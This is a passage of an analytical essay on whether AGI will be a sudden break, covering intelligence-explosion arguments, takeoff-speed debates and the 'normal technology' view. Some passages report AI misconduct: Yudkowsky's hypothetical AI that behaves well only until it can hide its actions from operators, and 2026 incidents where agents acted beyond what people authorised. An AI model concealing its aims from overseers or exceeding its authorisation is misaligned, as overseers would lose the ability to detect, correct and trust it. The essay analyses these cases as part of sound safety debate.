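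The reply also places the break at the automation of AI research rather than at AGI. A system could do all of AI research while still being poor at teaching children or negotiating a treaty, and the acceleration would then begin before AGI. If AI research turned out to need some rare human talent, AGI as ordinarily defined could arrive first without starting the acceleration.

### The comparison with apes

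Those who expect a break often point to human evolution. The futurist Anders Sandberg, whom Eden quotes, attributed the human lead over other apes to "a tiny increment in problem-solving ability and group coordination". Kurzweil makes a similar comparison in his remark about chimpanzees being just below a threshold. If so small a difference separates a species that uses sticks to catch termites from one that builds telescopes, a machine slightly more capable than people might be as far ahead of them as they are of other apes.

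The genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees is small, but a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Size alone cannot explain the gap between apes and people, because AI developers have tripled the computing power behind their systems many times, and no single tripling has produced a comparable gap.

The timing also weakens the comparison. By Yudkowsky's count, humans have been the most intelligent beings on Earth for about a hundred thousand years, and for most of that time they lived by hunting and gathering. Hanson observed in the 1998 debate that progress had sped up enormously over this period while human brains worked at the same speed. Sullivan credited language, money, writing and law with letting people form organisations that can do what no individual could. The biological difference let people accumulate knowledge, and that knowledge produced most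 of the visible change. So a modest difference in ability can have vast consequences, but in the one known case they took a long time to appear. Machines could be much quicker, since they can copy what they learn.

Unlike apes, AI systems also have access to accumulated human culture long before they match people at most tasks, because developers train them on the written record of human knowledge. Reaching human level will therefore not give them this access for the first time, as it did for our ancestors. The comparison with apes applies better to the later step from human level to superintelligence, and it leaves open how long that step would take.

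Human evolution is also the only case available to examine. Yudkowsky's later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* has a section on the "anthropic bias" in observing it. Only a species that had crossed such a gap would be around to write about it, so the human record may make big returns from small improvements look more typical than they are.

### Predicting minds greater than one's own

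Vinge's claim about foresight is separate from Good's explosion, since a single superhuman mind could baffle everyone even if it never built a successor.

Vinge argued that most animals adapt to problems no faster than natural selection works, but people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought minds that ran such simulations much faster still would differ from people as much as people differ from other animals. He called a human-like mind running very fast "weakly superhuman" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for minds of a different quality. To illustrate the difference, he suggested that a dog's mind sped up to live through a thousand subjective years might never reach a human insight.

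People could in principle follow the thoughts of a weakly superhuman mind if they had enough time, so the obstacle for a forecaster is its speed. Even unlimited time might not be enough to follow the thoughts of a strongly superhuman mind.

The claim can be made precise with chess. Someone who could always predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves, so a weaker player cannot always predict them. By the same reasoning, people cannot describe in advance an invention that only a superhuman mind could devise, since describing it in enough detail would amount to inventing it. Good had modestly made a similar point, asking "who am I to guess" what principles the later machines would use.

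But the same weaker player can confidently predict that Deep Blue will beat a beginner. Knowing a capable system's goal often makes the outcome easier to predict, even when it is unclear how the system will get there. Physical limits apply to any mind, so a forecaster can say that a superintelligence will not send a message faster than light. Competition for scarce resources may also make some behavior predictable. Vinge's argument rules out predicting plans and discoveries in detail, but it leaves room for conclusions about limits, incentives and results.

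Hal Finney made a related point in the 1998 debate by taking the popular comparison with insects literally. Insects understand nothing about people, yet a butterfly's behaviour includes a crude model of large animals as possible threats, which it uses successfully when it flies away from a human hand. Lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside people without predicting anything else about them. Finney concluded that humans might similarly predict some simple aspects of superhuman behaviour while missing nearly all of it. Such limited predictions could still leave out serious dangers, as a butterfly's model leaves out pesticides.

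In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson says he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, hoping for a more critical examination of it, and that 13 did. In reply, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This position is much weaker than his remark that things beyond the singularity are completely unknowable, and much easier to defend. Hanson complained that it seemed to mean little more than that big changes would come with superhumans.

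Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would be right to see the singularity as a horizon. He still preferred the word "singularity" because he expected a change like that from a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, to a human, and he doubted that such a person would remain the same person. He compared the change to an embryo becoming a child, which it sounds odd to describe as merely enhancing the embryo.

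On these arguments, the limit on foresight would begin with superintelligence, or with AGI systems so numerous and fast that nobody could keep up with them, not with AGI itself. A machine that only matches people is about as hard to predict as a person, and people predict one another well enough to run airlines.

### Three schools that partly conflict

In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) objects to the habit of combining these ideas into one, and gives each school a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

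| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Main advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive | Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything about it | Vinge |
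| Intelligence explosion | Minds that improve minds create positive feedback | The feedback rapidly produces superintelligence, not necessarily along a smooth curve | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Anyone who extends Moore's law to 2099, as Kurzweil did, assumes that the world after superhuman AI is predictable, which contradicts the strong event-horizon claim. They also assume that superhuman researchers will work at the pace of human ones, which contradicts the strong explosion claim. The strong event-horizon and explosion claims also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky doesn't spell this out. If nothing about the future after superhuman AI is predictable, then nobody can predict that it will contain a rapid ascent to superintelligence.

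The popular picture of AGI as a break combines Good's sudden rise in capability with Vinge's limit on foresight, and often adds one of Kurzweil's dates. The dates fit this picture worst because they come from extending a smooth curve. A forecaster can consistently use such a curve to estimate when AGI will arrive and expect the curve to fail afterwards, but the curve then supports only the estimated date.

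### The event horizon returns

For decades these were mostly the concerns of futurists and philosophers, but in 2025 the heads of leading AI companies took up the language. On 23 February, as Klainerman records, Elon Musk said, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." In June, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, opened *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman 2025) with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Fortune (2025) took this to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and reported a heated debate on social media.

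The rest of the essay is much calmer than its opening. Altman thinks the approach to superintelligence has so far been "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He writes that wonders become routine and people soon expect them. In his account, "the singularity happens bit by bit". Progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind from wherever one stands, but he describes it as "one smooth curve". Kurzweil had said much the same in his reply to Kelly.

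Altman doesn't treat the horizon as a limit on foresight either. He predicted systems capable of novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots doing tasks in the real world in 2027, and he expects that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. He finds it hard to imagine which discoveries people will have made by 2035. This roughly matches the chess argument, in which particular inventions are hidden but broad features can still be predicted.

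The image still conveys a point of no return, which is how Klainerman reads it. A traveller can cross a very large black hole's horizon gently, but would later reach the singularity and not survive. The blogger Zvi made a similar complaint about the essay, without the physics, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He accused Altman of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine, when the default is that it will not be. Altman does name safety problems that people must solve, and hopes to pass through superintelligence "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully".

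Altman's essay also includes Good's feedback. He writes that people can already use AI to speed up AI research, and that if they could do ten years' work in one year or one month, "the rate of progress will obviously be quite different". He calls this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguishes it from a system that rewrites its own code without help. Neither Altman nor Kurzweil explains how a mature version would fit with a single smooth curve.

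By September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, was asking for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" and called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. In October, Klainerman disagreed that AI had come close to sustaining its own improvement. He cited systems that modify their own software or propose better algorithms, and argued that improving particular components under human direction is radically different from a process that continues without that direction.

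Amodei's proposal makes sense only if people can still control the speed of progress, which is hard to reconcile with having passed a point of no return. Vinge would have doubted that they could. He wrote in 1993 that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat, because each advance in automation gives such an advantage that banning one only ensures that someone else achieves it first.

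## The argument that AGI is one point in a continuous series

In 2025, the same year Altman wrote of passing the event horizon, his company, OpenAI, published *How we think about safety and alignment*, which does not treat AGI as a threshold. OpenAI wrote that it used to expect AGI to be a "discontinuous moment" when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now regards the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness".

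The older view affected what OpenAI released. In 2019 it at first withheld GPT-2, a program that could write passable paragraphs, because it feared malicious use. OpenAI now explains that decision as practice for one decisive moment, which developers can only rehearse for by handling weak systems with more caution than those systems seem to need. Developers who expect a series can instead use the current system to learn how to make the next one safe. OpenAI therefore releases its systems in stages, a policy it calls iterative deployment, to find out how people use and misuse them and to give society time to adapt. This conclusion is convenient for a company that sells its current systems, so OpenAI's change of mind is weak evidence for the argument.

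In the same statement, OpenAI still predicted that the world after AGI would probably differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s, and it expected the transformation to start within a few years. The news site The Decoder summarised the new view as "steady, incremental improvements" in *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, but that phrase suggests slower change than OpenAI predicted.

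### Smooth in relation to computing power and research

Progress can be smooth relative to one quantity and abrupt relative to another. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) base their safety plan on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably, without large jumps, as computing power, research effort and data increase. They assume nothing about how much progress will happen in a year.

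The difference between plotting ability against time and plotting it against research effort matters if AI systems take over AI research. Suppose that general ability rises by one step whenever research effort doubles, and that effort has doubled every two years. If automated researchers then double the effort every three months, ability rises eight steps over the next two years instead of one step. The graph against time bends sharply upwards, while the graph against research effort continues along the same line.

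Shah and colleagues call expert-level skill at AI research a notable threshold and see a significant chance that crossing it would produce a large jump in capability over a short time. Their version of continuity is therefore compatible with much of Good's intelligence explosion. They hope that AI will also speed up safety work, so that people and machines together still put enough thought into each new step. This is the least secure part of the plan, because safety research would have to accelerate about as much as the rest of AI research, and people would have to trust the systems doing it.

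Shah and colleagues expect continuity partly because large jumps are rare in the history of technology and partly because of AI's record so far. They also make a general argument. When thousands of researchers with billions of dollars pursue one aim, the work splits into many subproblems. If all of these have to be solved, a breakthrough in one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If progress on one can substitute for progress on another, total progress is the sum of many contributions whose ups and downs partly cancel out. In both cases, a single discovery rarely moves the whole field very far. The argument is weaker for a completely new kind of AI, which could bring its own subproblems, and they say they would then have to rethink their approach.

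The assumption means they don't have to design protections that would work against any AI system, however powerful. They can prepare for the abilities that the next few increases in scale might bring, test their methods on each new system and correct mistakes. For example, a company that sees its models getting better at hacking can improve its detection of misuse before the models become dangerous. Shah and colleagues think developers would very likely miss some major problem if they went in one step from a chatbot to a system that could replace all human economic activity.

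The plan still works if a model suddenly improves at one narrow task, because its other weaknesses will limit what it can do in the world. The plan fails if a model goes from complete inability to reliable success in a single jump, if sudden gains occur across tasks generally, or if surprises come too often for emergency responses to be sustainable. Shah and colleagues also describe a surprise that no laboratory would control, in which an outsider discovers a technique that makes models already on the market much more capable, suddenly giving users abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

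### A slow takeoff that is not slow

Writers on AI use "takeoff" for the transition from roughly human-level AI to something far more powerful. According to AI Impacts, an AI forecasting research project, Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replaced these durations with an economic test. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he predicted a slow takeoff, meaning that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He likewise expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

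The word "complete" keeps the test from being trivial. Any year in which output doubles also falls within a four-year period in which output doubles, so the four years must end before that year begins.

| Time in which output doubles | Equivalent steady growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The world economy has recently grown by about 3 percent a year. Christiano's slow takeoff includes four years of growth at about six times that rate, followed by even faster growth. A takeoff could be slow under this definition and still reach a mathematical singularity. If successive doublings took eight, four, two and one years, output would rise sixteenfold in fifteen years. If the doubling time kept halving, all the remaining doublings would fit into the sixteenth year, and the curve would reach a singularity at the end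 of it.

The researcher Tom Davidson describes a similar progression. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes AI's share of the work of building new AI as rising from 1 percent to 2, 5, 50 and finally 100 percent. Shah and colleagues report that Davidson's median estimate was only three years between AI that could automate a fifth of human cognitive work, weighted by its economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate nearly all of it.

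Christiano based his prediction on the observation that a slightly worse version of a machine is usually easier to build than the machine itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. If AGI would transform the world, he reasoned, a slightly weaker system would transform it almost as much, and investors would have strong reason to fund it as soon as it became possible. The most powerful AI would then arrive in a world that weaker AI had already changed.

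I. J. Good, by contrast, thought that probably no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was "somewhere near to the critical size", so there would be a very short transition from no very good machine to a great many excellent ones. Shah and colleagues quote this passage, which dates from 1959. Good was wrong about usefulness, since many millions of people already use AI systems that fall short of AGI. He could still be right that the most important ability will appear late and spread quickly.

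*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, points out a drawback of measuring a takeoff by world output. AI may improve gradually while it is still too small a part of the economy to affect the total. Suppose the AI sector is worth 1 percent as much as the rest of the economy and quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3 percent. Total output then rises by about 6, 14 and 42 percent in the first three years and by 113 percent in the fourth. Over the four years before that last one, it rises by only 78 percent. This economy fails Christiano's test and counts as a fast takeoff, although its AI sector grew at the same rate throughout. If the sector tripled every year instead, the economy would pass. Because the test depends on both the smoothness and the speed of AI progress, a failure would not by itself show a jump in what AI systems can do.

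Christiano is not certain of his prediction and gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one third, according to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Learning from the systems that exist

If progress is continuous, a developer can measure each system and compare it with the last, and its faults will provide some evidence about the faults of the next. If a single break is coming, systems built before it are weak evidence about those built after it, so developers have to prepare for one moment, rely more on theory, and succeed the first time.

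*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an opportunity OpenAI had to learn in this way that year. During limited use inside the company, a model trained to work on its own for long periods failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not revealed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before making the model available again. The episode supports the policy of learning from use, but it is also an example of tests missing what a somewhat different model would do. OpenAI could recover because the use was limited and it could still switch off access.

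OpenAI had anticipated some of this difficulty. In its 2025 statement, it called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later systems and training methods. Even if general ability improves continuously, a particular safety technique may stop working, because it can depend on features that the next model lacks.

MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, published *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which presents only its author's views. The response takes "continuous" in its usual forecasting sense, meaning that progress follows the trend one would have extrapolated from past data. The author doubts that centuries of change within a few years could fit this description, and suspects that OpenAI uses the word to suggest something slow and gradual. Even accurate prediction would not help much if developers could predict only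 that events would be unmanageable. This is a good objection, though DeepMind's version of the continuity argument avoids part of it by making no claim about calendar time.

Zvi similarly argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that people who respond to exponential growth only in proportion to the effects they can already see will respond too late. If the owner of Kurzweil's lake waited until lily pads covered a tenth of the water, he would have little more than three doublings left. Measuring each system is therefore useful only if developers also extrapolate and act before the harm appears. Shah and colleagues accept this, and say that continuity justifies relying on trends when looking ahead.

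Some people go further and conclude that AGI should be reached sooner. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents this case on the grounds that an early takeoff is more likely to be slow and that time during the takeoff is worth more than time before it. Continuity alone does not support this conclusion, because it implies that time spent with advanced systems is informative, but not that hurrying to build them will leave more of that time.

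OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* suggests that empirical safety research could help decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches systems capable of recursive self-improvement. In a September 2026 essay published by OpenAI, the company's chief scientist attributed progress mainly to growing computing power, called for "extreme caution" and said that the company would withhold further scaling as needed. If ability rises smoothly with computing power, developers can limit it by not adding more. But the chief scientist thought that broader interventions were required, and a company that holds back alone may only fall behind its competitors.

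### Smooth curves and sudden behaviour

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay in a long online chat, and the two then argued about it directly. Yudkowsky did not dispute that weaker systems would precede the most powerful one, but he argued that a system with 95 percent of the technology need not have anything like 95 percent of the effect. He pointed out that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but these were not machines that flew 80 percent slower.

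Yudkowsky's clearest example was the neutron multiplication factor of a nuclear reactor, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. If a pile starts with a million neutrons and the factor is 0.999, about 45 are left after 10,000 generations. With a factor of 1.001 there are about 22 billion. The two factors differ by only 0.2 percent, and all the equations are smooth. He thought that self-improving AI might cross a similar line, beyond which its improvements would feed further improvements instead of fading out.

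The example supports his point about output better than his case for surprise. The physicists who built the first reactor in Chicago measured its approach to the critical point as they added material, and predicted when it would get there. People can see a threshold coming if they know which quantity to watch, but AI research has no agreed equivalent of the reactor's multiplication factor.

Yudkowsky's other main example is an AI system with aims that its operators would reject. If it could hide only 95 percent of the meaning of its actions, it would have good reason to behave well, since its operators would probably catch it if it misbehaved. A small gain in concealment, enough to hide everything, would remove that reason and could completely change the system's behaviour. Its earlier restraint might even reassure its operators, who would think it had learned to avoid what they considered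 bad. This case is harder for the continuity view than the reactor example, because the AI can affect people's measurements of it.

Some apparent jumps in test scores disappear when researchers choose a different measure, such as one that gives partial credit instead of marking answers right or wrong. But Shah and colleagues concede that people often care about the measure that jumps, and that researchers may identify the smooth one only afterwards. Yudkowsky had made the same complaint in 2021, when he wrote that somebody can always draw a straight line once they know which graph to draw.

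Christiano answered that sudden advances such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, happened because a large laboratory entered a field in which individual programmers had set the standard. By the time AI could transform the world, he expected competing companies to be investing so much that few easy gains would remain. He still expected dramatic acceleration. AI might double the speed of AI research in one year, double it again in six months and again in three. But he argued that if a system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month and would already have started the process.

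They also disagreed about the comparison with apes. Christiano thought chimpanzees were nearly useless at technology because evolution had never selected them for it, whereas engineers try to make each AI system as useful as they can. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had not selected humans for chemistry or metallurgy either. Yet a modest change in brains had made all these fields possible at once, he argued, so such designs exist and AI developers could come upon one. His example shows that such a step is possible, but it is little evidence of how likely developers are to take it before less general systems have transformed the economy.

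### What would change their minds

Christiano's view would be much less plausible if a company spent a billion dollars on a system and suddenly earned a hundred billion a year from it, or if an AI system transformed the world without a slightly weaker predecessor that had done nearly as much. He named two exceptions in advance. A sharp takeoff would be likely if people refused to use AI for AI research and then one day changed their minds, and his expectations would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending jumped to $1 trillion in a single year after totalling only $100 billion in all previous years. His prediction is thus partly about how investors and companies behave, and a government could make it false by holding back automated research and then allowing it.

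Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep most economic growth on its old path until an AI system was powerful enough to get around it. He therefore agreed that world growth of 10 percent in a year would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario, if it clearly came from widely used AI and not from recovery after a pandemic. He also said that trillions of dollars of AI investment and revenue before the end sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. But another ten years of increasingly useful AI without AGI would surprise him only mildly. His most confident claims concern what happens after the threshold, and Christiano complained that this left little to test beforehand.

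They did find one earlier test. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a school contest, by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave less than 4 percent. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems with gold-medal scores. On those figures the result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by more than four to one. But it concerns the speed of progress in only one skill, and both men had thought it unlikely. Christiano had also warned that the trend was too young to extrapolate so far ahead.

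DeepMind's version of continuity is easier to test because it can be checked against each new model. If an ordinary increase in computing power and research took a model from failure to reliable success across a wide range of tasks, the assumption would be false. A long run of smooth results would support it, provided that the tests measured the models' full abilities. They would not do so for a system that conceals what it can do, as in Yudkowsky's example.

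## The argument that AGI will not suddenly change society

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about how suddenly AI systems will improve. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the suddenness matters less than most people suppose, because firms and institutions take decades to absorb a powerful technology. If they are right, AI's impact would grow gradually even if its abilities improved suddenly.

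*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that AGI will not suddenly change society. It expects AI to transform the economy over decades, and it regards AI as a tool that people can and should control. The essay also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean trivial. Its claim is partly a description of today's AI, partly a prediction and partly advice about how to treat it.

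Later that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor summarized their core argument that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, and that the long path between the two gives people many chances to shape the result. They were puzzled that some readers came to agree with them because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing. They had never predicted that AI would stop improving, so they did not think that a weak new model would confirm their view or that a breakthrough would refute it. Test scores are therefore weak evidence about whether they are right, and evidence about how people use AI is more relevant.

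### Why AGI would not resemble the atomic bomb

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) contrast AGI with the goal of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. A working bomb made sense as a milestone because everyone could see whether the project had succeeded by whether the bomb exploded, and because the effect was immediate. The bomb helped to end the Second World War quickly and then changed relations between the great powers.

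Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to have neither property. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen concluded that AGI had arrived, while others saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people had different kinds of work in mind, and that the gap between general ability and useful work varies greatly by field. They imagine a much more competent successor to o3, built in the same way. It would play superhuman chess, because it could download a chess program, and it might satisfy some definitions of AGI. But it still could not learn a new skill from experience without retraining, and it would probably fail badly at many real-world tasks.

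They also do not think that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others. Hundreds of thousands of people in private companies know how to build AI systems, so no government could keep the methods secret. In May 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most six to twelve months behind American ones.

Their contrast leaves out a third feature of the bomb, that it affects people who never adopted it. Most of AI's economic benefits depend on firms changing how they work, but someone can use AI to attack a computer network without the victim changing anything. In November 2026, Zvi's *AI #195* reported another weekly rise in computer failures, which the affected organisations mostly blamed on AI overloading their systems or on crashes caused by hurried security updates. The report is anecdotal, but it illustrates how harm could spread faster than benefits. Slow adoption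 is a much better argument against sudden prosperity or sudden mass unemployment than against sudden damage.

### From a model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on research into how earlier inventions spread to describe how AI moves from the laboratory to the economy. They distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. A review on the legal site Jotwell applies these terms to law. Training the next language model is invention, building a better legal research tool with it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool throughout their work is diffusion. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan split diffusion into early adoption by individuals and a later stage of adaptation. The table combines his examples with obstacles that he and Kapoor describe in their essays.

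| Stage | Example | What can slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods and abilities | Large language models, the systems behind chatbots | Computing costs, data that only the real world can supply |
| Innovation in products | A code editor with built-in AI | Unreliable models, poor knowledge of customers' work |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Time to learn new habits |
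| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Old procedures, regulation, the need for many parties to agree |

Faster progress at one stage does little if the next stage stays slow. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm caused by the delay. Even the Industrial Revolution brought average growth of less than 3 percent a year, and it transformed the world because growth continued for decades. They add that the Roman Empire would have industrialised if inventing steam power had been enough.

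One obstacle to sudden change is reliability. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) described two ways that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, could be 70 percent accurate. It may always succeed at the same 70 tasks out of 100, in which case a firm can safely hand over those 70. Or it may have a 30 percent chance of failing at any task, so that someone has to check all of them. In the second case, the agent would complete ten tasks in a row without error less than 3 percent of the time. His team measured models that three leading companies had released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

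Programming is a good early test because programmers adopted AI agents sooner than most workers. Narayanan divides their work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone can take responsibility for. AI speeds up the second part, which he thinks was only about a third of the work. By Amdahl's law, the rule about bottlenecks discussed under automated research, even if coding became instant, the whole job would go only one and a half times as fast.

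Narayanan also denies that higher productivity has to destroy jobs. He and Kapoor looked at companies that blamed AI for laying off programmers, and found that all of them were under financial pressure. Employment of radiologists has grown since the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted, about ten years ago, that they would be practically extinct within five years. The number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, although machines came close to human quality nearly a decade ago. Narayanan explains this by saying that when work becomes cheaper, demand for it grows. But even when the number of jobs is stable, pay can fall and beginners can have fewer openings.

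### How quickly people are adopting AI

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the most popular evidence for rapid adoption, a chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. The chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until a person's friends join, and with services that were invitation-only at first or required a subscription. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million users. They also distinguish access from use. Almost a year after OpenAI added models to ChatGPT that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. Use of these models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model for users, so a product change can sometimes remove an obstacle to adoption very quickly.

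The kind of use matters in medicine too. The American Medical Association reported that a majority of doctors used AI, but its survey counted transcribing dictated notes as use. The share of doctors who said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to about 12 percent in 2024. This more serious use grew slowly, though two surveys cannot establish a trend, and both came before the AI agents of 2026.

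Even heavy use of AI need not produce much of value. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that competition in law and scientific research is so strong that gains from AI go into arms races between rivals. For example, AI has made lawsuits much easier to file, which gives lawyers more work but doesn't necessarily leave society better off.

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their minds about why adoption feels so fast. They first attributed the feeling to a bias that makes every current change seem larger than past ones, but now think it has a real cause. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to wait until they could afford a computer and a connection, and many learned to use it at work in the meantime. A new AI feature reaches everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has probably made diffusion slightly faster. Lee Vinsel, who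 writes about technology, considers even the experience ordinary, and in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) describes people as taking up AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

The figures for ChatGPT and for doctors fit the claim that people's use of AI has lagged behind what it can do, although they all date from 2025 or earlier. They are much weaker evidence about what would follow AGI, because people who expect AGI to change society suddenly also expect modest effects before it. Both sides would predict that the economy in 2026 still has to wait for people to check and deliver the work of machines.

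### Whether AI agents could spread themselves

The lag might shrink if AI itself did the work of adoption. Engineers and managers had to redesign factories for electricity, but an AI agent might read a company's manuals, connect itself to the company's software, test its own work and train the staff. OpenAI already sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its systems to their needs. A sufficiently capable agent could do those engineers' job at thousands of companies at once.

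Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely sceptical of agents as "drop-in replacements" for workers, because companies would still need to evaluate them and fit them into existing procedures. The journalist Derek Thompson cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who similarly says that AI cannot yet perform any job that existed in 2022 from end to end without supervision. This is good reason to doubt that agents are now driving their own adoption, but it gives little reason to think AGI would not do so, since AGI would by definition match people at most cognitive tasks, presumably including evaluation and integration.

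Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger answer is that many of the limits lie outside the AI system. A new medical treatment often needs trials on thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, and a cleverer machine cannot make patients recover or fall ill sooner. Getting licences, settling legal liability and winning public consent also take time. But some of the other delays come from ignorance or a shortage of skilled labour, and capable agents could remove those. A new company built around agents would have no old procedures to change and could take customers from slower rivals. The most likely result is rapid change in software and other lightly regulated work, and slow change in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect automation to reach different sectors at very different times.

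### Capability and power

Whether AGI would be dangerous is a separate question from how it would affect the economy. To address it, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change the environment. Capability is a property of the AI system, while power depends on what people connect the system to and allow it to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI" mixes capabilities with powers. Proving unsolved theorems and writing very good novels are capabilities. Ordering materials, directing experiments and giving instructions to people are powers, because someone has to permit them. A system might know enough to do medical research and still be unable to work as a medical researcher, because society would not let it experiment freely on patients. On this view, no level of capability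 makes human control impossible. Companies have business reasons not to deploy AI without oversight, and governments can strengthen those reasons with regulation. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI did not seem particularly hard, even without ensuring that its aims match human ones.

The distinction is useful, but capability can also help a system gain power. For example, a system that is good at finding flaws in software may obtain access that nobody granted. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly acted beyond what people had authorised.

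Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded to the incidents in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, their most substantial writing on AI safety since the original essay. They present their view as a middle ground between computer security specialists and the AI safety community, which mostly treated the incidents as a crisis of alignment, meaning a failure to give AI systems the aims that people intend. Their position has some merit, since people built the inadequate barriers and can build better ones. But the developers involved failed to prevent the incidents despite having money, expertise and strong commercial reasons to do so. This makes it hard to maintain that limiting an AI system's power is easy, though it does not refute the claim that people can do it.

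The incidents may also slow AI's spread through the economy. In Noahpinion's *Roundup #87*, the economist Noah Smith concludes that replacing workers with AI will be much harder than most people think. To make human workers obsolete, he argues, agents would have to act on their own initiative for long periods without supervision. A manager who has read about the incidents has good reason to keep supervising the agents. Evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about control could therefore support their prediction of slow adoption, but only if managers choose caution despite pressure from competitors.

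### The exception for self-improvement

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that recursive self-improvement could upset their argument. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they doubt that AI could speed up AI research without limit, but concede that they could be wrong, in which case recursive self-improvement might cause "some discontinuities in impact", even if wider diffusion remained slower. They call for systems that would give early warning of it, but don't think that watching for AGI would do this, because AGI could arrive long before recursive self-improvement or after it. In a footnote to the guide, they admit that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

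By July 2026 Narayanan had moved this concession from the footnotes to the opening of his argument. He told the conference that the normal-technology framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He now thinks companies can achieve some form of it in the laboratory. But he separates four developments that people often treat as one: AI that builds its own successors, AI that thinks like a person, AI that can transform the economy, and superintelligence. He argues that none of them implies any of the others. For example, a system might make its successors faster and cheaper without making them more creative, because computers can check speed and cost automatically but nobody knows how to measure creativity well.

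Narayanan also agreed, in one sense, with people who say that AGI is already here. He thinks that existing models could transform the economy without further improvement, if people spent a couple of decades making them reliable, connecting them to other systems and changing regulations. In 2025 he and Kapoor had called even a long-term transformation uncertain, but in 2026 he said that "we will definitely get there", though he still expected the change to be slow.

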